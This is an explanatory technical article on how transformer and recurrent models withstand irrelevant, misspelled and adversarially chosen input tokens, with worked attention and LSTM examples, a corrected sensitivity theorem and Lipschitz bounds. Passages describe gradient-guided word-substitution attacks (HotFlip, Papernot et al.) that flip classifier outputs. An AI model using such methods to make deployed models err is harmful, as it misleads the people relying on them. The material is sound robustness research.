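# Robustness of transformer models to irrelevant and adversarial input tokens

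## Attention, recurrence and the kinds of unwanted input

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of text through attention, which gives every part of the input a numerical weight and averages the parts by those weights. It is robust to unwanted input to the extent that its answers stay correct when the sequence contains something that ought to make no difference, such as a stray sentence, a typing error, or a word an attacker chose to cause a mistake. Before transformers became standard, most neural language systems were recurrent models, which read one word at a time and store what they have read in a single fixed-size state that they update with each word.

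The claim is that attention can give a high weight to the informative parts of an input and a weight near zero to the bad parts, so the bad parts should do little harm. A recurrent model has to absorb each word into its state, so a bad word affects everything the model computes afterwards. *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models* (Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) supports the claim with experiments, reporting that attention-based models withstood word replacements better than recurrent ones. However, the paper attributes this to a changed word disturbing few of the attention computations, rather than to attention giving bad words little weight.

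### Tokens, layers and one attention head

A tokenizer program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In vision models, a token is a patch of the image. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used embeddings of 512 numbers. It added a second list to each embedding to encode the token's position, because attention by itself takes no account of order.

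The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, six in the part of the original model that reads the input. Each layer revises every token's list of numbers in two steps, first attention and then a small feed-forward network. Attention runs in several parallel units called heads, eight per layer in the original model. Because the feed-forward network processes each position separately, an unwanted token can affect another token's representation only through the heads.

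A head multiplies each token's numbers by three learned matrices, which yields three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query of one token and the key of another determine how well the two match, and the value is what the second token contributes. For a position with query q, and tokens 1 to n with keys k and values v, the head computes:

score: sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √dₖ

weight: wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

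output: w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

Here dₖ is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large for training to work well. The middle line is the softmax function, which produces positive weights that sum to one. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices Q, K and V turns the three lines into the formula that Vaswani and colleagues give: Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V.

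Suppose a classifier must judge whether a review is favourable from the three-token input "great film Tuesday". The numbers below are invented, and each value is a single number, with positive numbers representing favourable evidence.

| Token | Score | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 3 | 0.84 | +1 | +0.84 |
| film | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0.04 | −1 | −0.04 |

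The output is 0.80, slightly below the 0.88 it would be without the stray token "Tuesday". Some loss is unavoidable because softmax gives every token it covers a weight above zero. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proved that even the useful token's weight must shrink towards zero as tokens accumulate.

Now suppose someone replaces "Tuesday" with a token that has the same value but a score of 4. The weight at that position rises to 0.71, the weight of "great" falls to 0.26, and the output becomes −0.45, which flips the verdict. So the protection depends entirely on bad tokens receiving low scores, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

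### One recurrent update

The simplest recurrent model updates its hidden state h at each token x by the rule

hₜ = σ(A xₜ + B hₜ₋₁)

where A and B are learned matrices and σ is a squashing function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps every entry between −1 and 1. Let the state be a single number that starts at 0, with A = 1 and B = 0.8, and feed in the same three tokens as +1, 0 and −1. After "great" the state is 0.76, after "film" it is 0.54, and after "Tuesday" it is −0.51. Here the irrelevant token has reversed the verdict.

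This contrast comes partly from the numbers chosen. A trained recurrent model can learn an A that maps "Tuesday" close to zero, just as a trained head can learn to give it a low score. But even if "Tuesday" entered as exactly 0, the state would still fall from 0.54 to 0.41 with these weights, because each step rescales and squashes the previous state. The recurrent model also keeps only its current state, so if later text shows that "great" was the word that mattered, the model cannot go back to it, whereas a head can still attend to it directly.

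Vaswani and colleagues described the structural difference as one of path length, the number of operations a signal must go through to get from one position to another. The maximum path length is constant in a self-attention layer and grows in proportion to sequence length in a recurrent layer. A short path carries harmful signals as readily as useful ones, but they discussed path length only in relation to learning long-range dependencies and made no claim about robustness.

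### The model families

Most of the older comparisons use the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, as the recurrent model. An LSTM adds a memory cell and learned gates to the simple update. The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old content the cell keeps and how much new content it takes in. A gate near zero can keep out most of an unwanted token, so an LSTM does not have to store everything in its input. Many LSTM systems also had an attention layer on top.

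BERT is a transformer that turns a text into vectors for a classifier to use. Its developers first trained it to predict hidden words in large amounts of unlabelled text, and users then fine-tune it on their own tasks. Every token attends to all the others, before and after it.

Decoder-only language models, such as the GPT series, predict the next token from the ones so far. At each position, they set the attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so an unwanted token can alter only its own position and those that follow it. However, an unwanted token anywhere in the input can still affect the prediction, because the prediction comes from the last position, which, as Veličković and colleagues point out, attends to the whole input.

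State space models such as Mamba are recurrent models whose update, hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, is linear in the state, with no squashing function. In Mamba, Aₜ and Bₜ depend partly on the current token, so the model can retain its memory through an uninformative token, but the input also partly determines what the model forgets. Hybrid models alternate state space layers with attention layers.

### Irrelevant, perturbed and adversarial tokens

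Suppose a classifier correctly judges the review "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude" to be unfavourable.

An irrelevant token carries no evidence about the answer, and nobody chose it to do harm. In the review "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. The restaurant is on Mill Street," the second sentence is irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the restaurant. Researchers who insert such text as a test call it a distractor. A distractor doesn't have to be language. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words made of random letters in front of benchmark questions.

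A perturbed token is one that has been altered or replaced in an otherwise unchanged input, such as "waitor" in "The soup was cold and the waitor was rude." *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) separates natural noise, such as spelling errors in real text, from synthetic noise, such as random letter swaps. A misspelling can make the tokenizer split a word into more pieces, so that one wrong letter changes several tokens and shifts the position of everything after them.

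An adversarial token is chosen by searching for one that makes the model err. Suppose a review reads "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude." An attacker tries forty synonyms for "rude" and keeps "discourteous" because it makes the classifier return "favourable", although a human reader would see the same complaint. An adversarial token can replace a word, as here, or be added to the text, and readers often can't identify it from the text alone.

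Robustness to one kind of unwanted input does not carry over to the others. First, irrelevant text leaves the evidence intact and competes with it for attention weight or for room in the hidden state, whereas a perturbation may destroy the evidence itself, as when a typo falls on "rude". A model could therefore handle one problem well and the other poorly. Second, a test with random changes estimates the average damage, while an attacker needs only one change that works. If a model withstands 999 of 1,000 possible replacements, it will almost always pass a random test, but an attacker who can try all 1,000 will always find the one that works.

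*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap by comparing random and adversarially chosen tokens at the same randomly selected positions. The tests covered six small decoder-only models, four from the GPT-2 series and two from Qwen2.5. To choose each adversarial token, HotFlip used the model's gradients to shortlist 50 replacements, tried each, and kept the one that most raised the negative log-likelihood, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, the smallest GPT-2 model's negative log-likelihood rose from 3.92 on clean text to 4.81 with random tokens and 5.38 with chosen ones. At 30%, the figures were 8.52 and 11.03. The chosen tokens did more damage in all six models at both rates. These models are old and small, and an attacker who also picked the positions would presumably do more damage.

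Robustness to one kind of harmless change seems to carry over somewhat to others. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) ran nine models under 24 variations, including paraphrases, added random strings and different sampling temperatures, and found that the types of variation behaved much like interchangeable noise. They did not test adversarial attacks and warn that their conclusions may not extend to them. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, a model that resists token-substitution attacks can still be vulnerable to attacks that use paraphrases or character-level edits.

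Many evaluations test only harmless changes because finding a near-worst adversarial input takes many queries, each adapted to the model's earlier responses. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark, left out adversarial robustness for this reason. It scored each model by its worst result over a set of meaning-preserving edits.

### How researchers measure robustness

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on clean inputs minus accuracy on altered ones. When an attacker makes the alterations, researchers often report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of the model's originally correct answers that become wrong under attack. If a model got 100 inputs right and the attack makes it get 30 of them wrong, the rate is 30%.

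Either figure depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, explains that checking every permitted change is computationally intractable, so testing with a particular attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A low attack success rate may therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak.

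Other measures track changes in the model's internal representations. Hsieh and colleagues used the relative change, ‖z − z′‖ / ‖z‖, where z is the vector for the original input and z′ the vector for the altered one; 0 means no change, and 1 means a change as large as the original vector. Chan and colleagues used centered kernel alignment, which compares whole sets of such vectors and falls as the sets become less alike. These measures are useful for tracing a token's path through the model, but a representation can change a lot without changing the answer. Output measures can also give different results from one another. In the smallest GPT-2 model, replacing 30% of tokens altered the generated text about as much as replacing 30% of whole words, but raised the negative log-likelihood considerably more.

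Benchmark averages also hide changes on individual questions, because gains and losses cancel. *The Illusion of Robustness* therefore computes the change for each question, which is the model's chance of answering correctly with the irrelevant text minus its chance without it. It measures instability as the mean absolute change, minus the part that repeated sampling alone would produce. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the pseudo-words left average accuracy unchanged at 78.0%, but instability was 4.3%, and accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 19.7 points on average. Gains and losses also largely cancelled in *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a test of models that locate items on a computer screen. A change of visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions, 378 for the worse and 320 for the better, and the net effect on accuracy was not statistically distinguishable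 from zero.

A weak model can look robust on several of these measures because it has little accuracy to lose, which is known as the floor effect. A model that scores 4% can drop by at most 4 points, however badly the unwanted text disrupts it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder benchmark, GPT-4.1 started from 3.8%, and its instability under the same kind of pseudo-words was only 1.0%. Zhang and colleagues caution that such a small figure can partly reflect the floor effect. The attack success rate avoids most of this problem by leaving out questions the model already got wrong.

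The opposite distortion occurs at the top of the scale. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues scored consistency without regard to correctness, counting a question as robust only if the model gave equivalent answers under all 24 variations. Clean performance explained 92.4% of the variance in that score. They conclude that robustness emerges once a model masters a task, which is plausible for harmless changes. This complicates comparisons between architectures, because a transformer that is better at a task than an LSTM will tend to look more robust whether or not attention is the reason. Testing both models on inputs that both answered correctly helps, though the stronger model may still have favored those answers by a larger margin.

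## How an unexpected token disturbs a recurrent hidden state

Each hidden state of a recurrent model feeds into the next, so replacing one token can in principle change every later state. How much those states change depends on the model's learned weights.

### Following the change from step to step

Take the simple update from the previous section, hₜ = σ(A xₜ + B hₜ₋₁). Suppose someone replaces token k and leaves the other tokens alone, and call the resulting change in the state Δₖ. Since the later tokens are the same as before, the change can reach the next state only through B. If the change is small, then

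Δₖ₊₁ ≈ Jₖ₊₁ Δₖ, where Jₖ₊₁ = Dₖ₊₁ B

Here D is a diagonal matrix that contains the slope of σ for each entry of the state. J is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one state with respect to the previous one. Repeating the step up to the last position n gives

Δₙ ≈ Jₙ Jₙ₋₁ … Jₖ₊₁ Δₖ

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) analysed this product because training sends error signals backwards through the same matrices. Since the slope of the hyperbolic tangent is never above 1, the disturbance shrinks exponentially with the number of steps if B shortens every vector by at least some fixed fraction. It can grow only if B lengthens some vectors, and even then the flat parts of the curve may cancel the growth. The disturbance stays roughly its original size only if the factors average out close to 1. That balance is delicate because the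 model reuses B at every step and, as *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies* (2017) points out, any gain other than 1 compounds exponentially.

In the "great film Tuesday" example, B was 0.8 and the slopes at the last two tokens were about 0.70 and 0.74. A small change in the state after "great" would therefore shrink to about a third of its size by the end (0.8 × 0.70 × 0.8 × 0.74 ≈ 0.33).

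Swapping a word is often a large change, though, and then the product can mislead. Pascanu and colleagues divide the possible states into basins, each leading to its own resting state. If B = 2 and no further input arrives, the state settles near 0.96 from any positive starting point and near −0.96 from any negative one. A token that moves the state from 0.9 to 0.2 therefore has almost no effect after six steps. If it moves the state to −0.2 instead, the sign stays wrong until a later token reverses it.

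### One retention factor for wanted and unwanted input

The simplest case drops the squashing function and keeps a single number as the state:

hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + b·xₜ

Here a is the retention factor, the share of the old state kept at each step, and b scales the new token. If the state starts at zero, the final state is the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by b and by a once for every later step. An input k steps before the end therefore keeps a fraction aᵏ of its original effect. The table compares a disturbance 20 steps before the end with a useful signal 40 steps before the end.

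| Retention factor a | Disturbance, 20 steps back | Signal, 40 steps back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | practically 0% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 13% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.05 | 265% | 704% |

With a = 0.95, a disturbance that entered at the same strength as the signal ends up 2.8 times as large because it is more recent. Lowering a shrinks the disturbance but shrinks the signal even faster. At a = 1, the model keeps both in full. A value above 1 favours the older input, but the state then grows without limit on long texts. No value of a keeps the signal while removing the disturbance, because the same factor applies to every token.

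The model can avoid this by learning to map useless tokens close to zero, as described in the previous section, or by making the retention factor depend on the token.

### How LSTM gates keep a token out

The LSTM does the latter. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024), a paper on training these models, attributes most of the development of recurrent architectures to the difficulty of learning to remember past inputs. Longer memory also preserves unwanted input unless something keeps it out. Hochreiter (1997), who introduced the LSTM with Jürgen Schmidhuber, described its multiplicative units, now called gates, as protecting the error signal from unwanted perturbations.

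In its usual modern form, an LSTM computes the following at each token:

input gate: iₜ = s(U₁xₜ + W₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

forget gate: fₜ = s(U₂xₜ + W₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)

output gate: oₜ = s(U₃xₜ + W₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃)

new content: gₜ = tanh(U₄xₜ + W₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄)

memory cell: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hidden state: hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The logistic function s turns any number into one between 0 and 1, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the U, W and b are learned. The forget gate replaces a with a separate value for each entry of the memory cell, recalculated at every token, and the input gate does the same for b. The original LSTM had no forget gate, which is equivalent to fixing a at 1. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added it because, on continuous input, the state could otherwise grow indefinitely and cause the network to break down.

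In another invented example, one memory cell contains 0.80, representing a favourable review so far, and the token "Tuesday" would write −1. If the model has learned to set the input gate to 0.02 and the forget gate to 0.99 for such words, the cell becomes 0.99 × 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.77, so the token barely changes it. The protection is incomplete because the logistic function never quite reaches 0 or 1. With a forget gate of 0.99, only 37% of the old content remains after 100 tokens, even if the input gate blocks every one of them.

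If "Tuesday" is replaced with a misspelling that the model rarely saw in training, the gates may not take sensible values, because training adjusted the matrices for familiar tokens. The gates depend on the token itself, so a token that the model should ignore helps determine whether the model ignores it. If the input gate comes out at 0.9 and the forget gate at 0.4, the cell becomes 0.4 × 0.80 − 0.9 = −0.58. The cell has lost more than half of its earlier value, and the new token's contribution has reversed its sign. The altered hidden state then enters the gate equations at the next step, so the model may also mishandle the ordinary word that follows. An attacker can search for tokens with this effect. Mamba has the same weakness because its retention also depends on the input.

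### How long a disturbance lasts in trained models

The equations allow almost any behaviour, so we need to measure how trained networks respond. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs and three other recurrent designs to classify reviews as positive or negative, then approximated each network by a linear one near its resting states. In that approximation the state splits into separate components, each with its own retention factor, and the aᵏ rule from the scalar example applies to each.

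In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, most components of the hidden state faded within a few tokens. The slowest took about 1,000 tokens to fall to 37% of its size, and the next two took about 100. Over an average review of about 175 words, the slowest component would keep about 84% of its size. This component acted as a running tally of sentiment. Positive words pushed it one way and negative words the other, while neutral words had much smaller effects.

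A trained recurrent model can be quite selective. A stray "Tuesday" hardly changes its running tally of sentiment, but "delicious" in a sentence about some other restaurant would count almost in full, wherever it appeared, because the network stores it exactly as it stores relevant evidence. A stray "not" could do harm differently, by changing how the network reads the words that follow. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, on an artificial task in which "not" affected the next four steps. The network had learned short-lived components to track this effect. The "not" itself would therefore fade quickly, but any words it caused the network to misread would remain in the tally.

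Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) tested this more directly in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* by giving an LSTM language model the same words after different beginnings. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* and replaced the part before ", and" with random passages from elsewhere in the novel. They recorded how long each unit's activation differed between versions while the model read the identical second part. For about 70% of the 635 units they could measure, the difference had fallen halfway in under three words. For about 13% it took more than seven words, and a few units still differed considerably after more than 20. When a full stop separated the two parts, most units showed almost no effect of the earlier text.

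The slow units are few, but a lasting disturbance in them could influence what the rest of the network stores, because units with longer timescales tended to have more strong connections to the input and forget gates of other units (a correlation of 0.31). However, Chien and colleagues replaced whole passages of more than ten words, and a single wrong token would presumably have a smaller effect. They also measured activations, and a changed activation may not produce a wrong prediction.

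Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, found that whether a disturbance to the hidden state grows or fades can depend heavily on the input that follows. They ran a trained 228-unit LSTM twice with all inputs set to zero, from starting states that differed by at most one part in ten million per entry, and the two runs eventually diverged completely. When they fed the same LSTM real text, even runs that started far apart converged after about 70 steps. Chaotic behaviour may not be typical even without input, since Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020), in *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, found that the state of a network without input almost always settled at a single point. For ordinary text, the evidence suggests that most of a disturbance fades within a few words, but a small part can last for a whole sentence or review if it affects information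 the model has learned to retain.

### Early studies of altered input

Before transformers became standard, researchers also tested how altering words affected the output of recurrent models. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but they are consistent with the measurements above.

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, altered the text that an LSTM language model had already read and measured how much worse it predicted the next word, using perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better). They used the standard collections Penn Treebank (news articles) and WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles). The model used about 200 tokens of context on average. Beyond the most recent 50 tokens, shuffling the words made no difference, but replacing them with random text did, so the model still retained rough information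 about the distant topic.

Khandelwal and colleagues found that when the next word had already appeared within the last 50 tokens, deleting its earlier occurrences raised perplexity by almost 9%, while replacing them with other words raised it by up to 14%. When the word had appeared only further back, replacing it had hardly any effect. This would be expected if the hidden state still held the details of recent tokens but had lost those of older ones. The researchers had not trained the model on altered text, and they note that such training would probably reduce the damage.

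An attacker can do far more damage than random replacement does. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. With full access to the model, they unrolled it into a chain of steps and computed the Jacobian of its output with respect to each word's embedding. They used this to find the direction in which to move the embedding, then substituted the dictionary word closest to that direction. They repeated this until the classification changed. The model misclassified all 2,000 training reviews after an average of 9.18 word changes per review, in reviews averaging 71.06 words.

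The 100% figure is limited evidence about recurrence. The attack did not have to preserve meaning, and it changed the start of one review to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one" by replacing "I" with "Excellent". A model that tallies sentiment words would respond to that change. The classifier also averaged the LSTM's outputs over all positions, so a disturbance could change the classification without lasting to the end of the review. The model was only 78.21% accurate on unseen reviews, and the experiment had no attention-based model for comparison.

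### What attention on top of an LSTM repairs

Many later LSTM classifiers replaced the plain average with attention. *Attention Meets Perturbations* (Kitada and Iyatomi, 2021) describes a common design in which the recurrent network computes a hidden state for every position, and the classifier then receives an attention-weighted average of those states.

Attention over the hidden states makes up for the loss of old signals. In the scalar example with a = 0.95, the final state keeps only 13% of a signal from 40 steps back. But the state at the signal's position contains all of it and none of the disturbance, which comes 20 steps later. If attention gives that state nearly all the weight, the classifier receives the signal with little loss or disturbance.

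However, attention can't remove the disturbance from the states that follow it. Five steps later, the state still contains 77% of the disturbance, and an attention weight can only scale the whole state up or down. The model also computes the attention scores from these states, so the disturbance may shift the weights as well. The design that Kitada and Iyatomi describe is bidirectional, with a second recurrent network that reads the text from end to beginning. The disturbance can therefore also reach the states at earlier positions, and there may be no unaffected state for attention to select.

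Khandelwal and colleagues measured a related trade-off by adding a cache to their language model. The cache stored past hidden states and raised the probability of words that had followed states similar to the current one, measuring similarity with the same exponential of a dot product that softmax attention uses. Without the cache, perplexity on words that had appeared only more than 50 tokens back was 28% higher on Penn Treebank and 53% higher on WikiText-2. But the cache made predictions worse for words that had not appeared in the context at all, which were about 36% of the words in Penn Treebank and 20% in WikiText-2. For these words, it had nothing useful to retrieve but still spread probability over the irrelevant words it had stored. They suggested letting the model ignore the cache when no past word stood out.

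## How one changed token spreads through self-attention

In a recurrent model, a disturbance reaches a distant position only if it persists through every step in between. In self-attention, a changed token can directly affect every position that attends to it within a single layer. Hsieh and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the change is small at most positions. They offer this theorem in response to the objection that such direct spread makes self-attention more fragile than recurrence.

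### The sparsity theorem

Take one attention head and a sentence of n tokens, each represented by a vector xᵢ of d numbers. Leaving out the division by √dₖ, as Hsieh and colleagues do, the score between the query of token i and the key of token j is

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼ

where W_Q and W_K are the learned matrices that produce queries and keys. The n scores for one query form a row. Now add a vector Δx to token j and leave the other tokens alone. In every other token's row only the score for token j changes, and it changes by

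xᵢᵀz, where z = W_Q W_Kᵀ Δx

The vector z is the same for every row, so the score changes a lot only where xᵢ points roughly along z or directly away from it. If the tokens point in many different directions, few will point in either of these two.

The theorem assumes that each xᵢ is equally likely to lie anywhere on the unit sphere, the set of vectors of length 1, and that Δx has length at most δ. Then

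average of |xᵢᵀz| ≤ Cδ/√d

probability that |xᵢᵀz| ≥ ε is at most Cδ/(ε√d)

Here ε is any threshold, and C = ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖, where the norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix W can lengthen a vector.

For example, with d = 768 (as in BERT-base), C = 10 and δ = 0.5, the score of a token pointing exactly along z could change by as much as 5. The average change is at most 5/27.7 ≈ 0.18, and on average the scores of no more than 18% of the other tokens change by 1 or more.

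The printed proof contains an error. It takes the average of each coordinate of xᵢ to be 1/√d, on the grounds that the d averages are equal and their squares sum to 1. But each average is zero, because a coordinate of 0.3 is exactly as likely as one of −0.3. It is the squared coordinates of a single vector that sum to 1. The bound still holds if we work with squares:

average of (xᵢᵀz)² = ‖z‖²/d, since each of the d squared coordinates averages 1/d by symmetry

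average of |xᵢᵀz| ≤ √(average of (xᵢᵀz)²) = ‖z‖/√d ≤ Cδ/√d

The repaired argument also gives a stronger second statement, with C²δ²/(ε²d) replacing Cδ/(ε√d). In the example, the share of tokens whose score changes by 1 or more is now at most 3.3% instead of 18%.

### From a changed score to a changed output

A small change in a score matters little, but softmax turns large ones into drastic changes of weight. Let α be the weight of token j in some row and s its score. Then α = eˢ/(eˢ + r), where r is the sum of the exponentials for all the other tokens. Changing token j leaves r alone, and rearranging gives r = eˢ(1 − α)/α. If the score rises by Δ, the new weight is eˢ⁺ᐃ/(eˢ⁺ᐃ + r), which simplifies to

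α′ = αe^Δ / (1 − α + αe^Δ)

| Starting weight α | Δ = 0.18 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.0027 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.94 | above 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |

The same softmax can limit a token's influence or let the token dominate the attention head, depending on Δ. In the numerical example, the average change was at most 0.18, and the worst-case change was 5. A token with an initial attention weight of 0.001 takes half of all the attention if its score before softmax rises by only 6.9.

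The output also depends on the token's value vector, which the theorem ignores. Write v and v′ for the old and new values of token j, and m for the weighted average of the other tokens' values, which stays the same because their weights keep the same proportions. The head's output then changes by

α′(v′ − v) + (α′ − α)(v − m)

If the score does not change, the second term vanishes and the first remains. In "great film Tuesday", "great" had a weight of 0.84 and a value of +1. Replacing it with a token that has the same score and a value of −1 would lower the output by about 1.7, from 0.80 to −0.89. The disturbance, as the theorem defines it, would be zero. A token that carries the evidence normally has a high weight, so attention passes on most of the damage when that token changes.

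*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) splits the effect of one changed token in nearly the same way, and shows that both terms shrink in proportion to 1/j at position j. The proof relies on each token receiving at most a fixed multiple of 1/j of the attention at that position. This bound rules out the dangerous case, where one token receives nearly all the attention however long the text is.

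### The changed token's own position

The theorem also leaves out the changed token's own row, where the query changes and all n scores can therefore move at once. *From Small to Large* (2025) shows that if no score in this row moves by more than Δ, no weight grows or shrinks by more than a factor of e^(2Δ). One factor of e^Δ comes from the exponential of the weight's own score and the other from the sum that softmax divides by. With Δ = 0.1, a weight can rise by at most about 22%, but with Δ = 1 it can rise more than sevenfold.

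Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the sensitivity of this row has no upper limit if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. They traced this to the effect of a token on its own output. Standard self-attention therefore has no Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest K such that a function's output never changes by more than K times the change in its input.

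A small change to one token can cause a much larger change in the output of self-attention, as an example with three tokens shows. Each token is a single number that also serves as its value, and the score is the product of two tokens. If the tokens are 0, 10 and −10, the first token's scores are all 0, its attention is uniform and its output is 0. Changing the first token to 0.1 makes its scores 0.01, 1 and −1. Softmax then gives the most weight to 10, and the output rises to 5.8, 58 times the change in the input. If the other tokens are 100 and −100, changing the first token from 0 to 0.01 produces an output of about 57.5, or 5,750 times the change. Attention shifts towards one of the other tokens faster when those tokens are further apart.

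Normalisation layers in practical transformers rescale the token vectors, so the inputs are not arbitrarily large. Kim and colleagues point out that self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded, though the constant depends on the permitted range.

### Real embeddings and later layers

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that tokens are spread uniformly over the sphere. If they are spread evenly over only r of the d directions, the same calculation gives Cδ/√r for the average change. With r = 10, the limit in the example rises from 0.18 to 1.6. Clustering of this kind is plausible deep in a network. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, cite earlier work arguing that attention on its own brings token vectors closer together from layer to layer, although normalisation and the feed-forward networks counteract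 this.

A word replacement is usually not a small change either. Two random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are about 1.41 apart, nearly three times the δ of 0.5 in the example. The theorem also fixes Δx before drawing the other tokens at random, whereas an attacker reads the sentence first and can look for a replacement whose z points towards the tokens that matter.

The size of C may be the largest problem. Hsieh and colleagues expect it to stay moderate because training usually penalises large weights. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) computed a related quantity for pretrained BERT and GPT-2, the squared length of the token vectors times a number derived from the eigenvalues of the query-key matrix. It was roughly 100 to 1,000. If we rescale the tokens to length 1, as the theorem requires, C must be at least that large, even with the usual division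 by √dₖ. For δ = 0.5 and d = 768, the limit on the average score change is then roughly 1.8 to 18, or higher. The actual changes may be much smaller, since most replacements won't point in the direction that the matrices stretch most. But a limit of 18 is too loose to be useful, so the theorem can't explain why a trained BERT would be robust.

The theorem describes a single layer. After it, every position has changed at least slightly, so all the queries, keys and values in the next layer differ from the originals. Hsieh and colleagues' plot for BERT shows the change concentrated at a few positions after the first layer, then spreading gradually over the whole sentence.

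*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) traces how a disturbance caused by irrelevant padding tokens spreads through all the layers. The disturbance that enters at each layer depends on m·e^(−g), where m is the number of padding tokens and g is the gap between their scores and those of the informative tokens, so it shrinks exponentially as the gap grows. The analysis then multiplies each layer's contribution by the Lipschitz constants of all the layers that follow. If each of eleven later layers could double a disturbance, the bound on its final size would be 2,048 times its original size, although the disturbance in a real model may be much smaller.

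Hsieh and colleagues contrast self-attention with a simple recurrent network, where replacing token j alters every state from j onwards. But replacing a token also alters the attention output at every position that can attend to it. The theorem treats most of those changes as negligible, while the contrast counts every changed recurrent state, however small the change. If small changes were ignored in both cases, many recurrent disturbances would count as sparse too, since most units in the LSTM that Chien and colleagues measured lost the effect of earlier text within a few words. A left-to-right recurrent network also leaves all earlier states intact, whereas in BERT a change can reach positions on both sides. Hsieh and colleagues separately measured the sizes of the changes in trained models, and those measurements are better evidence than the contrast.

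### What Lipschitz bounds can establish

A Lipschitz constant is attractive because it covers every possible attack at once. If K = 10 and the output must move by 1 to flip the answer, no change to the input shorter than 0.1 can flip it. Castin and colleagues showed that for n tokens with vectors no longer than R, the constant of one attention head is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

where V is the value matrix and A the combined query-key matrix, including the division by √dₖ. For fixed weights, this grows in proportion to √n. They also proved that the growth rate can't be improved in general. When V leaves vectors unchanged, some inputs reach at least √(n − 1)/2 at any realistic length.

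The √n comes from the number of positions affected. Suppose every token attends almost entirely to the same token, and V again leaves vectors unchanged. Moving that token by 1 moves each of the n outputs by about 1, so the combined change has length of about √n. This is the opposite of the sparse case in the theorem. The input to a classifier that uses only one of those positions would change by about 1, but a further attention layer would receive n changed tokens.

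On real text the growth was usually slower. Castin and colleagues fed BERT and GPT-2 passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. They computed the local Lipschitz constant of individual attention layers, which is the most a layer can amplify a very small change to a given input. It grew roughly as the fourth root of the passage length n, so a passage four times as long was about 40% more sensitive, while √n growth would have doubled the sensitivity. In pretrained GPT-2, however, growth could exceed √n, apparently because longer passages also produced longer token vectors. The researchers could make BERT's layers follow the √n rate by feeding vectors of realistic length directly into them, but there may be no sentence that produces those vectors.

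Yudin and colleagues showed that the sensitivity also depends on how attention is distributed. Softmax responds most strongly when two tokens have a weight of ½ each, and hardly at all when one token has nearly all the weight or when many tokens share it evenly. For two tokens with weights α and 1 − α, the largest amplification is 2α(1 − α), which is 0.5 for an even split and 0.02 for weights of 0.99 and 0.01. Small changes in the scores therefore barely affect the weights of a head that attends almost entirely to one token. Replacing a word can still change them a lot, because a token's weight can go from 0.001 to 0.96 when its score rises by 10, as the table above shows.

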